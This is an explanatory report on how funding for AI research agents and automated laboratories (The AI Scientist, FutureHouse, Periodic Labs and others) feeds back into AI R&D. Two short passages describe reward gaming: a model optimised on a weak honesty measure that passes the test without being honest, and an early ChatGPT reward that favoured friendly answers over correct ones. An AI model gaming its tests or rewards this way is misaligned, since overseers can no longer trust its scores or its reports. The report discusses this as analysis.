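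Each paper cost less than $15, and the system could produce hundreds in a week. The team called them "medium-quality". All were about machine learning, including work on image generators and language models. Lu and colleagues said they wanted to bring AI agents to the whole process of AI research, so the system was meant for AI R&D, and they hoped to extend it to science in general.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removed the need for a human-written starting program. The system writes its own code and explores a tree of experiments. It runs several versions in parallel, tries to repair some of the failures and builds on the most promising successes. It first gets a basic version to work, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and finally removes components one at a time to see which ones matter. Each experiment can run for at most an hour, and a whole paper takes from several hours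 to more than 15.

### How good the papers were

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026, *Nature*) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The human reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned.

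The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. Three papers are also too small a sample to judge quality well. If each had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time. If each had only a 30% chance, at least one would still get in about two-thirds of the time. The typical paper was probably worse than these three, because people had chosen them from a larger set of outputs, checking among other things that the code ran and did what the paper claimed. Common failures included naive ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, and inaccurate citations.

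To compare many more papers, the team used an automated reviewer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66% on conference papers from 2025, which its language model couldn't have seen in training. Human reviewers had scored the same in an earlier experiment at another conference. But the automated reviewer was much more lenient, approving 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers in their experiment.

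Papers scored higher with this reviewer as the team used newer language models and allowed more experiments per paper. The trend is more trustworthy than the absolute scores, because the reviewer's leniency affects every model's papers. It implies that the scaffold gets more useful each time a frontier developer releases a better model, even if the scaffold's builders do nothing. A charity that builds a research agent can therefore expect the agent to get better at AI R&D over the years, even if the charity only ever works on chemistry.

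### Who paid, and what Sakana did next

Public and philanthropic money helped to pay for The AI Scientist, an agent designed to automate AI research. The *Nature* paper acknowledges grants from Schmidt Futures (a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt), NSERC (a Canadian government research funder), the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, and a private donation. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) presents the system as breakthrough research co-authored by Jeff Clune, one of the institute's faculty members.

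The effect of that money is harder to judge. The acknowledgements give no amounts, and most of the team worked for Sakana AI as employees or consultants. The company had the idea, the staff and a commercial interest, so it might well have built the system without grants, though perhaps somewhat later or with less testing.

Sakana has since moved further into AI R&D. In June 2026 it announced a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which it describes as "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI". The lab builds on earlier work in which a language model invented a method for training language models. In October the company said it would also train its own language models from scratch. It plans to release the first, a small one, in spring 2027 (Sakana AI, 2026).

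AI research has benefited from The AI Scientist before other sciences have. In March 2026 the agent still worked only in computer science, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), although its creators expected the technology to work in other fields. Sakana AI also expects others to adapt the method.

### Why machine learning is easy to automate

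That order makes practical sense because machine-learning experiments are programs, which language models are good at writing. If a program crashes, the agent can read the error message and act on it. Many datasets are free to download. The result is usually a number, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, so the agent can tell immediately whether a change helped. With funding for enough computers, it can also run a hundred small experiments at the same time.

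AlphaEvolve typically tests thousands of candidate programs. Suppose it needs to test 5,000 and each test takes ten seconds. One computer would finish in about 14 hours. If each test took a day at a laboratory bench, the same search would take nearly 14 years. Running tests in parallel would help in both cases, but renting ten more computers is much easier than equipping and staffing ten more laboratories.

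The costs differ as much as the times. Determining one protein structure can cost about $100,000, which would pay for more than 6,600 papers at The AI Scientist's 2024 price. A computational researcher can therefore afford many more attempts. The comparison doesn't measure value for money, because a protein structure can be useful for decades and most of those papers would not be.

Robots can narrow the gap. Prein and colleagues' experiments on predicted materials covered 16 targets in three days, or one every four and a half hours. But a robot can't make cells divide faster or shorten the months a patient needs to respond to a drug. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and may only partly answer the question. An agent in biomedicine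 has to learn from few, late and error-prone results. Novikov and colleagues put problems that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

Because of this difference in feedback speed, the same general agent will often speed up AI research more than the science its funder cares about. If an agent halves the time researchers spend on planning, coding and analysis, a project made up entirely of those tasks takes half as long, but a biology project that spends 80% of its time waiting for experiments becomes only 10% shorter. The same calculation applies to the Gemini kernel, which was only one part of the training run.

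However, some experiments in frontier AI research are also slow and expensive. A new training method may work on a tiny model and fail on a large one, and testing it at full scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The AI Scientist's one-hour limit rules out such tests. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing per candidate, which is more than enough for a kernel but far too little to train a frontier model. Agents can therefore speed up small experiments and software engineering more easily than the final tests that decide what goes into a new model.

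Alignment research shares some of machine learning's advantages, since its experiments are mostly programs and many run quickly. But it often lacks a trustworthy score, for the reasons Chan and colleagues gave. An agent that optimises a poor measure of honesty could produce a model that does well on the test without being more honest. Better measures would let safety researchers use loops such as AlphaEvolve's for more of their work.

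### Research agents explore a narrower range of ideas

Fast experiments are less useful if the agent keeps testing similar ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs, including The AI Scientist's, and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas across 155 research areas in 12 fields. In each run, they gave the agent five related papers and asked for a new idea. Most of the agents could also search for more papers.

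They then measured how different the ideas were, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Within a research area, the AI ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers, and this gap appeared in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. The AI ideas' average distance from the five starting papers was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for later human papers that cited those papers.

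Of the AI agents' ideas, 90.4% introduced a new method, but only 10.5% posed a research question that was absent from the starting papers.

Four of the five language models were fairly small, so more capable models might do better. Results from the fifth, GPT-5.4, offer limited support for this. Unlike the other models' ideas, its ideas resembled papers cited about as often as the human follow-on work. But they varied less than the human papers, with a spread about 11% lower, and citations to similar papers are a weak guide to an idea's value. The study also stopped at the idea stage, and experiments produce surprises that can send a researcher or an agent in a new direction.

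Narrowness may be only a moderate handicap for AI R&D. Making a kernel faster is an old problem that needs a new method, and so is much of the work of making training cheaper or raising a model's test scores. Agents that are good at this work can deliver many small gains like Gemini's 1%. They seem less likely to produce an idea like the transformer, which changed what the field worked on. If progress in AI depends mainly on such ideas, current agents will speed it up less than one might expect from their output of papers and programs.

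### Open-source copies

Anyone can now use either kind of agent without paying Google or Sakana for the scaffold. The code for both versions of The AI Scientist is available under a permissive licence. Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, but other developers have built similar systems from its published description. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as examples.

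Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. It also got good results for the cost using language models with freely downloadable weights. Nine problems are a small test, and matching a published record is easier than setting it, since the later team knows a better answer exists. Still, the method was easy enough to reproduce that Google's lead in the scaffold itself can't have lasted long.

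Because these copies exist, a charity that pays for another general-purpose scaffold has less counterfactual effect. A company that wants to automate machine-learning experiments can already download one, and frontier developers can build their own. A charity may do more for science by paying for evaluators in its chosen field, such as a reliable simulation of how a battery electrolyte breaks down. Such evaluators take months of expert work to build, and one for electrolytes would be little direct help in speeding up a kernel. Developers could still use it to train a general model, as with the hypothetical foundation's 500 research problems, so the funder would also have to decide who gets access to it.

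## A charity that builds AI scientists: FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

FutureHouse is a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that builds general research agents, mostly for biology. Google and Sakana had commercial reasons to build theirs, but FutureHouse began with donations, so it is a better example of what philanthropy can lead to. About two years after its launch, it spun out a company that raised $70 million from investors.

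### Who paid for it

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in 2023 and expected its work to take ten years. MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025) reports that Rodriques had studied the brain at MIT and concluded that even if scientists had all the facts needed to explain it, nobody would have time to read them. White, a computational chemist, had early access to GPT-4 and had already built a language-model agent for science.

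FutureHouse credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt with making its first two years possible. It also lists support from Open Philanthropy (a large American grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and "the AI Safety Institute". It doesn't specify what the last two paid for, or which country's institute it means. The NSF may have contributed computing time, since FutureHouse trained some of its agents through the National AI Research Resource Pilot, which the NSF leads.

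Open Philanthropy's purpose is clearer. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* records that in March 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,946,250 over two years for benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well language models can do biology research. It made the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. A funder worried about AI has a reason to pay a laboratory that wants to automate research, because nobody can judge how dangerous a model might be in biology without measuring what it can do.

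When FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a large set of questions about practical biology research, it thanked Open Philanthropy. FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and kept 20% private to detect models trained on the public ones.

### PaperQA and Aviary

FutureHouse's first agent, PaperQA, answers questions from the scientific literature. A language model turns the question into a keyword search, and software splits the papers it finds into passages. The model then scores and summarises the most promising passages and writes an answer from the best summaries. If the evidence seems insufficient, the agent can search again or follow citations to other papers.

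In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for people who had a biology-related PhD or were studying for one. But it declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, so it answered 66.0% of the whole test correctly, about the same as the people's 67.7%. The team tried general models from several companies, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did best at the summarising step. The software is open source.

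Aviary, released in December 2024, supplies environments for training agents. Each environment combines a set of tasks with tools and a way of scoring the result. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) describes five environments. Three are scientific: designing DNA constructs, answering questions using research papers and making proteins more stable. The other two use school mathematics problems and questions about Wikipedia articles.

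The team used Aviary to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. For the DNA tasks, they first trained it to imitate 2,841 successful attempts by a larger model, because the small one could solve only 1% of the problems. Then they repeatedly had the small model make its own attempts and trained it on the successful ones. The trained agent matched one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, at less than a hundredth of the cost per attempt ($0.00066 against $0.07). When it tried each question 945 times and chose the most common answer, it scored 89%.

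The DNA questions came from LAB-Bench. Narayanan and colleagues used 500 of the published questions as training tasks and wrote new ones for the final test. FutureHouse had written LAB-Bench, partly funded by an Open Philanthropy grant, and within a year of that grant it was using part of the benchmark to make agents better at biology.

### ether0

ether0, released in June 2025, is a language model that reasons about chemistry. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, started from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. They first trained it on about 14,000 examples of reasoning by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Many of those examples reached the wrong answer, but the team only needed them to teach the model how to reason at length. The rest of the training used reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry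 problems, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula or predicting the product of a reaction.

In this kind of training, the model answers the same problem several times and a program marks each answer. An answer's "advantage" is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

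Such wasted problems could make up as much as 90% of a batch, so the team kept a list of problems that the model had recently solved on some attempts and failed on others, and drew part of each batch from that list. The method doesn't depend on chemistry, so a developer could use it to train a model on mathematics or code. But it was a small step beyond existing work, because other researchers had already used a similar method to select problems before training.

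The final stage ran on 384 H100 GPUs for four days, and the cloud company Voltage Park donated much of the computing. Ether0 predicted reactions with 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples, while a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reached 64.1%. Ether0 also beat the general models of the time on every type of problem that required it to write out an answer. But the training removed most of Mistral Small's ability to hold a conversation or follow general instructions. FutureHouse released the model's weights, the test questions and the programs that mark the answers.

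### Robin and Kosmos

Robin combines agents based on PaperQA2 with one called Finch that analyses data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear waste, and suggested a laboratory test for this. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 existing drugs.

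Human researchers tested five of the top candidates, gave Robin the results and then tested ten drugs from its next round of suggestions. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased the cells' uptake of test beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. That gap is a good reason to check an agent's statistics. The experiments used cells in a dish, so they don't show that ripasudil helps patients.

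Kosmos, the successor to Robin, starts from a dataset and a broad question and runs for up to 12 hours. Its agents keep a shared record of their findings, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, call a structured world model. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses, adds summaries of the results to the record and uses the record to choose the next tasks. An average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in the launch announcement *Kosmos*, set a price of $200 per run and did not name the underlying language models.

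Experts checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them correct. Kosmos did well on statements that came from a data analysis (85.5%) or from the literature (82.1%), but much worse on statements that interpreted the two together (57.9%). These percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretive and 11 of those were correct, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Even so, interpretation is where a scientist most needs to be right. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance.

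One of Kosmos's seven reported discoveries concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. In data from mice of different ages, Kosmos found that as neurons there age, their genes for flippases become less active. Flippases are proteins that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. When that fat reaches the outside, it acts as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases and get eaten. The team found the same pattern, though weaker, in a second mouse dataset, and a similar trend in human data. This evidence all concerns gene activity, and laboratory tests of the mechanism were still under way at launch.

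Seven scientists who tried Kosmos estimated that a run did work that would have taken them 6.14 months on average. The team calculated 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per data analysis. More than half of the 4.1 months is reading time, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to analyse one dataset. The team's figure is therefore a better measure of how much work Kosmos does than of how much time it saves a scientist, especially as someone still has to find the useful results.

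### The spinout

On 5 November 2025, the day Kosmos launched, FutureHouse announced Edison Scientific, a company to develop and sell its agents. Rodriques and White (2025), in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, wrote that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest. They thought building a product and supporting customers was the wrong use of donations, and that for-profit funding would bring in "much more capital much more quickly". Donations would go to basic research that had no other funder. Part of the team and the agents' public platform moved to the company. The two founders would run both organisations for the time being, with controls to prevent self-dealing.

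Six weeks later, Edison announced that it had raised $70 million. *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (Rodriques and White, 2025) lists Triatomic Capital and Spark Capital among the lead investors, and "the CEOs of multiple frontier AI labs" among the individuals who joined them. Edison also has a grant from Britain's ARIA.

This looks like a clear example of crowding in. Donors paid for the early research, when it was unclear whether the agents would work, and investors arrived once drug companies wanted to buy the agents. The ratio of private to charitable money is unknown because FutureHouse gives no total for the Schmidts' donations. Comparing the round with Open Philanthropy's grant alone would give a ratio of about 24 to 1, which is far too high because it leaves out the main donors.

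The donations attracted less than $70 million in additional investment, because investors would have provided some of that money anyway. White had built a working agent before FutureHouse existed, ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund language-model companies, and Isomorphic Labs' 2025 round showed that they would fund AI drug design too. The founders could probably have started a company in 2023, though perhaps a smaller one. If investors would have given them $50 million by the end of 2025 without any charity, for example, the donations attracted only the other $20 million. A company might not have released so much of its work, so the charity's more distinctive contribution could be releasing PaperQA, Aviary and ether0 openly.

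Much of the private money seems to go to medicine. In June 2026 Edison Scientific (2026) announced a partnership to create biotechnology companies, beginning with work on a drug already in clinical development. In its hiring notice, Edison appealed to software engineers who would rather find cures than sell advertising. If some of them would otherwise have worked for frontier AI developers, Edison slows AI R&D slightly by hiring them.

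But some of the money pays for AI R&D. Rodriques and Hinks say that long Kosmos runs tend to chase spurious correlations. They say that fixing this will probably require better underlying language models, which they are working on. A company that sells research agents will keep running into general problems like this one, whatever its customers use the agents for.

### What AI developers could use

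The biology results, such as a possible eye treatment and an explanation of why neurons die, are almost useless for AI R&D. Kosmos would also need changes before it could do much machine-learning research. It analyses a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes that a person has prepared, and at launch it couldn't fetch public data by itself or take directions during a run.

Its shared record is easier to reuse elsewhere. Any developer who wants hundreds of agents to work on one problem needs some way to pass findings between them, and Mitchener and colleagues describe theirs in general terms. Aviary is even easier to reuse, because its software lets users swap in a different task, agent or training method, and two of its environments have nothing to do with science. But Aviary's counterfactual effect is probably small, because the training method was already known and frontier developers have other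 sources of training environments.

The clearest reuse of FutureHouse's work has been the use of its tests for safety evaluation. The US and British AI safety institutes included the DNA questions in their joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the model scored 87% on them. LAB-Bench is also part of a public library of evaluations that runs on the British government's testing software, as Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* shows. It is much harder to tell whether frontier developers have used the training environments, because developers seldom disclose what they train on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about FutureHouse's agents and its earlier training tools in the newsletter *Import AI 411*, but that shows only that people at one developer had heard of them.

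Test questions can also end up in training data without anyone choosing to use them. Websites have copied LitQA2 without the marker that lets developers filter it out, and Narayanan and colleagues think it plausible that language models have now trained on it. Because LitQA2 has only a few hundred questions, the main harm is that the test becomes less reliable for everyone, including the safety institutes. LAB-Bench keeps 20% of its questions private, which is an easy way to protect against this. A funder could ask for a larger private share, or for evaluators to keep the whole test to themselves.

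The Schmidts fund work on both sides of this question. They support AI safety research through their organisation Schmidt Sciences, and Eric Schmidt has personally invested in Periodic Labs, a startup co-founded by GNoME's co-leader. A donor who funds both kinds of work can't assume that the safety grants offset the rest. Safety researchers would gain most if the agents the donor funds were good at safety work, but FutureHouse trained and tested its agents mainly on biology and chemistry.

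## Startups with automated laboratories: Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

Edison's agents mostly work with existing papers and data. Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, two American startups, are building laboratories where AI chooses the experiments and robots do much of the physical work. They want to train AI on the results, which nobody else would have. Investors have put roughly $1.6 billion into the two companies.

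### Experiments as a reward

FutureHouse used programs to score ether0's answers during reinforcement learning, but this score, called the reward, can also come from other sources. For the first version of ChatGPT, it came from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and later co-founded Periodic, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* that this reward was higher for friendly answers but didn't reflect whether the mathematics was correct. Developers have since added programs that check mathematical answers or run code.

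Periodic wants physical experiments to do the same job for materials. The model predicts a material's property, a robot makes the material, an instrument measures it, and the result trains the model. The founders don't think published results are good enough. One of their engineers found that reported values of a single physical property varied by many orders of magnitude, and scientists rarely publish failures.

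Periodic's main goal is a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. At ordinary pressure, the best ones known work at up to about 135 kelvin (−138 °C). In a hypothetical cycle, the model reads about related compounds, uses quantum-mechanical simulations to discard weak candidates and picks one to make. It then makes four predictions of the temperature below which the compound will superconduct: 10, 28, 40 and 60 kelvin.

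A robot mixes powders of the ingredients and heats them in a furnace. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, the other founder, compares this simple task to the work of a coffee-making robot at San Francisco's airport. Next, an instrument directs X-rays at the sample. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so the pattern helps identify which compounds have formed. If the intended compound has formed, another instrument cools the sample and measures its resistance to find the temperature, say 25 kelvin, at which it drops to zero.

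The four predictions were wrong by 15, 3, 15 and 35 kelvin. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the answer of 28 kelvin and the reasoning behind it, and less likely to answer 60 kelvin. The model then picks another compound. If the furnace had produced the wrong compound, the model would have learned nothing about superconductivity from this cycle, but the failure could still help it plan the next synthesis.

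### How much training a laboratory can supply

Experiments produce scores more slowly than reinforcement learning uses them. The standard setup in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) scores 768 answers per training step, 16 for each of 48 mathematics problems. Prein and colleagues' laboratory tested 16 materials in three days. At that pace, one training step would take 144 days if every answer needed its own sample, and Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 steps.

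Periodic can get round much of this. In the example above, one sample was enough to score four answers. A computer can also use the same measurement to score later models' answers to that question, as easily as it scores answers to a mathematics problem. Simulations can score answers too. In a job advertisement, Periodic Labs lists three training tasks: identifying compounds from X-ray patterns, predicting crystal structures and planning syntheses. The checks it mentions are calculations, which are slower than testing a program but don't require laboratory experiments. Most of the training therefore probably runs on computers, with the laboratory supplying new data and results used to correct the simulations.

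Cubuk argues that a physical reward is hard to cheat, and a model certainly can't make a sample superconduct by claiming that it does. But software or people still have to interpret the measurements, and they can misinterpret them, as happened with the autonomous laboratory that reported 41 new compounds in 2023. If a model had been rewarded for each of those compounds, its training would have reinforced the mistakes.

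Periodic's first model, Neon, is meant to help with interpretation. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, Periodic released it in mid-September 2026. Neon has about a trillion parameters, and Periodic trained it on its own laboratory data to read X-ray patterns. It beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic designed. A model like this could make rewards more accurate, but any models that Periodic trains on its scores will also learn its errors.

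A laboratory can also use AI without training a model on its results. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that ran 18 experiments on growing thin films of a battery material. The agents kept a written explanation of the process, revised it as results came in, and found that the films grew best between 650 and 690 °C. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent system, which found four new superconductors that experiments confirmed. Two of them work at 6.7 and 6.8 kelvin, far below the record. The thin-film agents' written explanation is attractive for a funder worried about spillover, because it is about one material and doesn't improve the underlying language model.

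### Periodic's money

Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, and Cubuk, who led GNoME at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic in May 2025. That September, it raised a $300 million seed round (a startup's first large investment) at a valuation of $1.3 billion (Maini, 2026, *Periodic Labs*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Fifteen months earlier, the largest seed round for a startup using AI in materials science had been CuspAI's $30 million (Fortune, 2025).

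In March 2026 Periodic was reportedly in talks to raise another $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion. By May the valuation had risen to $7.5 billion, according to gentic.news's summary of a Forbes report. The lead investor was AMP, a new investment vehicle founded by Anjney Midha, who had backed Periodic's seed round while at Andreessen Horowitz.

The round seems to have closed. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a $750 million investment at a $7.5 billion valuation, dated 3 June 2026, and puts Periodic's total funding at $1.07 billion. However, Maini's profile, updated in September, still lists only the seed round. It reports that Periodic has 64 employees and attributes the higher valuation to early sales, since the company had not yet made a major scientific discovery.

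### Lila and "scientific superintelligence"

Lila works in more fields than Periodic, covering biology and chemistry as well as materials. Flagship Pioneering, an American firm that creates biotechnology companies, founded it in 2023. Lila raised $200 million in March 2025 and another $350 million that October, at a valuation of more than $1.3 billion. On 1 December 2026 Amazon announced Discovery Labs, a program of up to $100 million that pairs its researchers with Lila's AI and robotic laboratories. They will test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials, as Newsroom America reports.

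Lila's stated aim is "scientific superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but Lila's phrase could mean AI that does so only at science. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, thinks such specialised systems might be the best route to long-term safety, because an AI that advances fundamental science doesn't need to be good at persuading people or modelling their minds. Aguirre makes a similar argument for narrow tools.

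Training can make a model narrower, as when ether0 lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. But a system better than any scientist at choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting results would have most of the skills that AI R&D needs. It would be much easier for its builders to leave out persuasion than machine learning. Labenz's argument therefore addresses the risk of manipulation better than the risk that AI research will move too fast.

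### Training methods

Periodic's training methods are the quickest way for its work to reach AI R&D, because reinforcement learning works in much the same way whether the score comes from a furnace or a mathematics problem. Khatri and colleagues provide an example of how general this research can be. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how a model's success rate *R* rises with the amount of computing *C*, and fitted this curve:

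*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the computing needed to reach half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. A model that starts at 0.21 with a ceiling of 0.61 would reach 0.41 at *C*mid. Developers can use the curve to predict from a short run whether a method is worth a longer run. Many popular techniques only helped models approach the ceiling faster, but more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

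The team tested this on mathematics and code, but the equation contains nothing specific to those subjects. The paper lists one of the researchers, Rishabh Agarwal, as affiliated with Periodic, but he did the work at Meta. The paper therefore came from Meta's spending, though it is a good indication of the expertise Periodic has hired.

Periodic now does similar engineering itself. In a job advertisement, it says its researchers run reinforcement learning on thousands of GPUs. The new engineer will write GPU kernels and speed up copying new weights from the machines that train a model to those that generate its answers. The engineer will also contribute to SGLang, Megatron and Ray, open-source tools that other AI developers can use. Any frontier developer could benefit from this work, but it would probably have solved the same problems anyway, so the counterfactual effect is likely small.

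Periodic may contribute more through methods for learning from slow and expensive results. Zitnik wants such methods for biomedicine, but they could also help with full-scale tests of frontier models. An agent that had learned to extract as much information as possible from each furnace run might be better at choosing which large training run to try next. Periodic would have a commercial reason to keep such a method secret, so it might reach other developers only when employees changed jobs.

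### Customers that make chips

By March 2026 Periodic reportedly had paying customers in the semiconductor industry. Midha's *Investing in Periodic Labs* (2025) reports that the company was helping chip manufacturers deal with heat, which limits how fast chips can run and how tightly engineers can pack them. Periodic says in its launch statement (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, 2025) that automating materials design could "accelerate Moore's Law", the trend towards more transistors on each chip. Midha presents Periodic's approach as the way to restart that trend, but as an investor Midha has an interest in saying so.

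Work on better chips counts as AI R&D, so this spillover is part of Periodic's business plan. It will be slow, because a chipmaker has to find a promising material, show that it survives manufacturing and change its factories before any AI developer benefits. Chipmakers have large research budgets of their own, so Periodic may only make some improvements arrive sooner. Lila's work for Amazon could also help AI developers if the coolants end up in data centres.

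A grant-maker could avoid much of this by funding research on magnets or battery materials instead of chip materials, but a company could still use the same trained model for its semiconductor customers.

### Researchers who leave, and may return

More than 20 researchers left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies to join Periodic, according to *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research* (Parisi, 2025). Periodic's hiring, like Edison's, may slow AI R&D.

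A rough calculation suggests that the delay is short. If frontier developers employ 5,000 researchers between them (an invented but plausible number), 20 researchers are 0.4% of the workforce, and they do 2% of the work if each is five times as productive as the average. If replacing them takes a year, the developers lose about a week of progress, or less if computing power limits progress more than people do.

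OpenAI's experience also suggests that even senior people are replaceable. Barret Zoph led its post-training team, which turns raw language models into useful assistants, until Fedus took over in October 2024. Fedus left in March 2025. OpenAI still built GPT-6 Astra after replacing the head of this important team twice in about six months, though nobody can know whether its models would have been better if both had stayed.

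Replacing people is harder for the field as a whole than for a single company. When OpenAI hires a researcher from Google, Google is left with a gap, and the field can fill it only when someone new enters. But Periodic's advertised salary of $300,000 to $400,000 for one engineer gives talented people a strong reason to enter the field.

Some of the researchers may also return to frontier developers, as Greg Brockman did after working on Evo 2, taking what they had learned about slow rewards. Periodic is too young for us to learn much from where its employees go next. A frontier developer could also license Periodic's model, Neon, or buy the company. Neon's skill with X-ray patterns would add little to AI R&D, so a buyer would probably gain more from the people than from the model.

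Other senior people have since left for science startups, but not all of them have left AI R&D. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, raised $215 million for Warp Sciences, which is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist for AI, co-founded Discovery Loop in August 2026. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) describes the company's goal as solving problems in "machine learning, science and engineering". Discovery Loop has 43 people and $1.2 billion, some of it from Google's parent company, Alphabet. A researcher who moves there from Google may well keep doing AI R&D, perhaps with more freedom. Even at Periodic, some of the people hired from AI companies still spend their days improving reinforcement learning.

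### How much of the money is public or charitable

Most of the startups' funding is venture capital. Eric Schmidt and Jeff Bezos invested in Periodic as individuals and will profit if it succeeds, whereas the Schmidts' donations to FutureHouse earn no return. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so its $1.2 billion isn't philanthropy either.

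Governments do fund some work of this kind. Lila has a British grant, and the US Air Force awarded a contract to Radical AI, a smaller startup with robotic laboratories in Brooklyn, to search for alloys for hypersonic flight. Periodic, by contrast, has planned to give grants to academic researchers.

Public money probably mattered more before these companies existed. GNoME, which helped make Cubuk's reputation, started from the government-funded Materials Project. Robots at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory were also making new materials from powders before Fedus and Cubuk founded Periodic. Without this work, investors might have waited longer to invest, although ChatGPT's success had already made them keen to back people like Fedus.

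A new grant would make little difference to Periodic's pace, since even $10 million is less than 1% of what it has raised. The money could do more for scientists elsewhere. If the founders are right that the literature lacks failed experiments and consistent measurements, a funder could pay for an open database of both, perhaps using the robotic laboratories that the US national laboratories are building. Frontier developers could also train on the database, but this would mainly make their models better at materials science.

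## The US national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US government's main AI-for-science program. The Department of Energy leads it and runs much of it through its 17 national laboratories. President Trump launched it in November 2025, partly to speed up AI itself.

The department has unintentionally helped AI advance before. Its laboratories were buying graphics processors (GPUs) for science years before AI companies wanted them in large numbers.

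### Graphics processors before the AI boom

Nvidia and AMD designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation for millions of points at once. Simulating burning fuel or a nuclear explosion also requires this. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, credits the Department of Energy with launching the computing revolution that underlies AI when it adopted GPUs in partnership with Nvidia.

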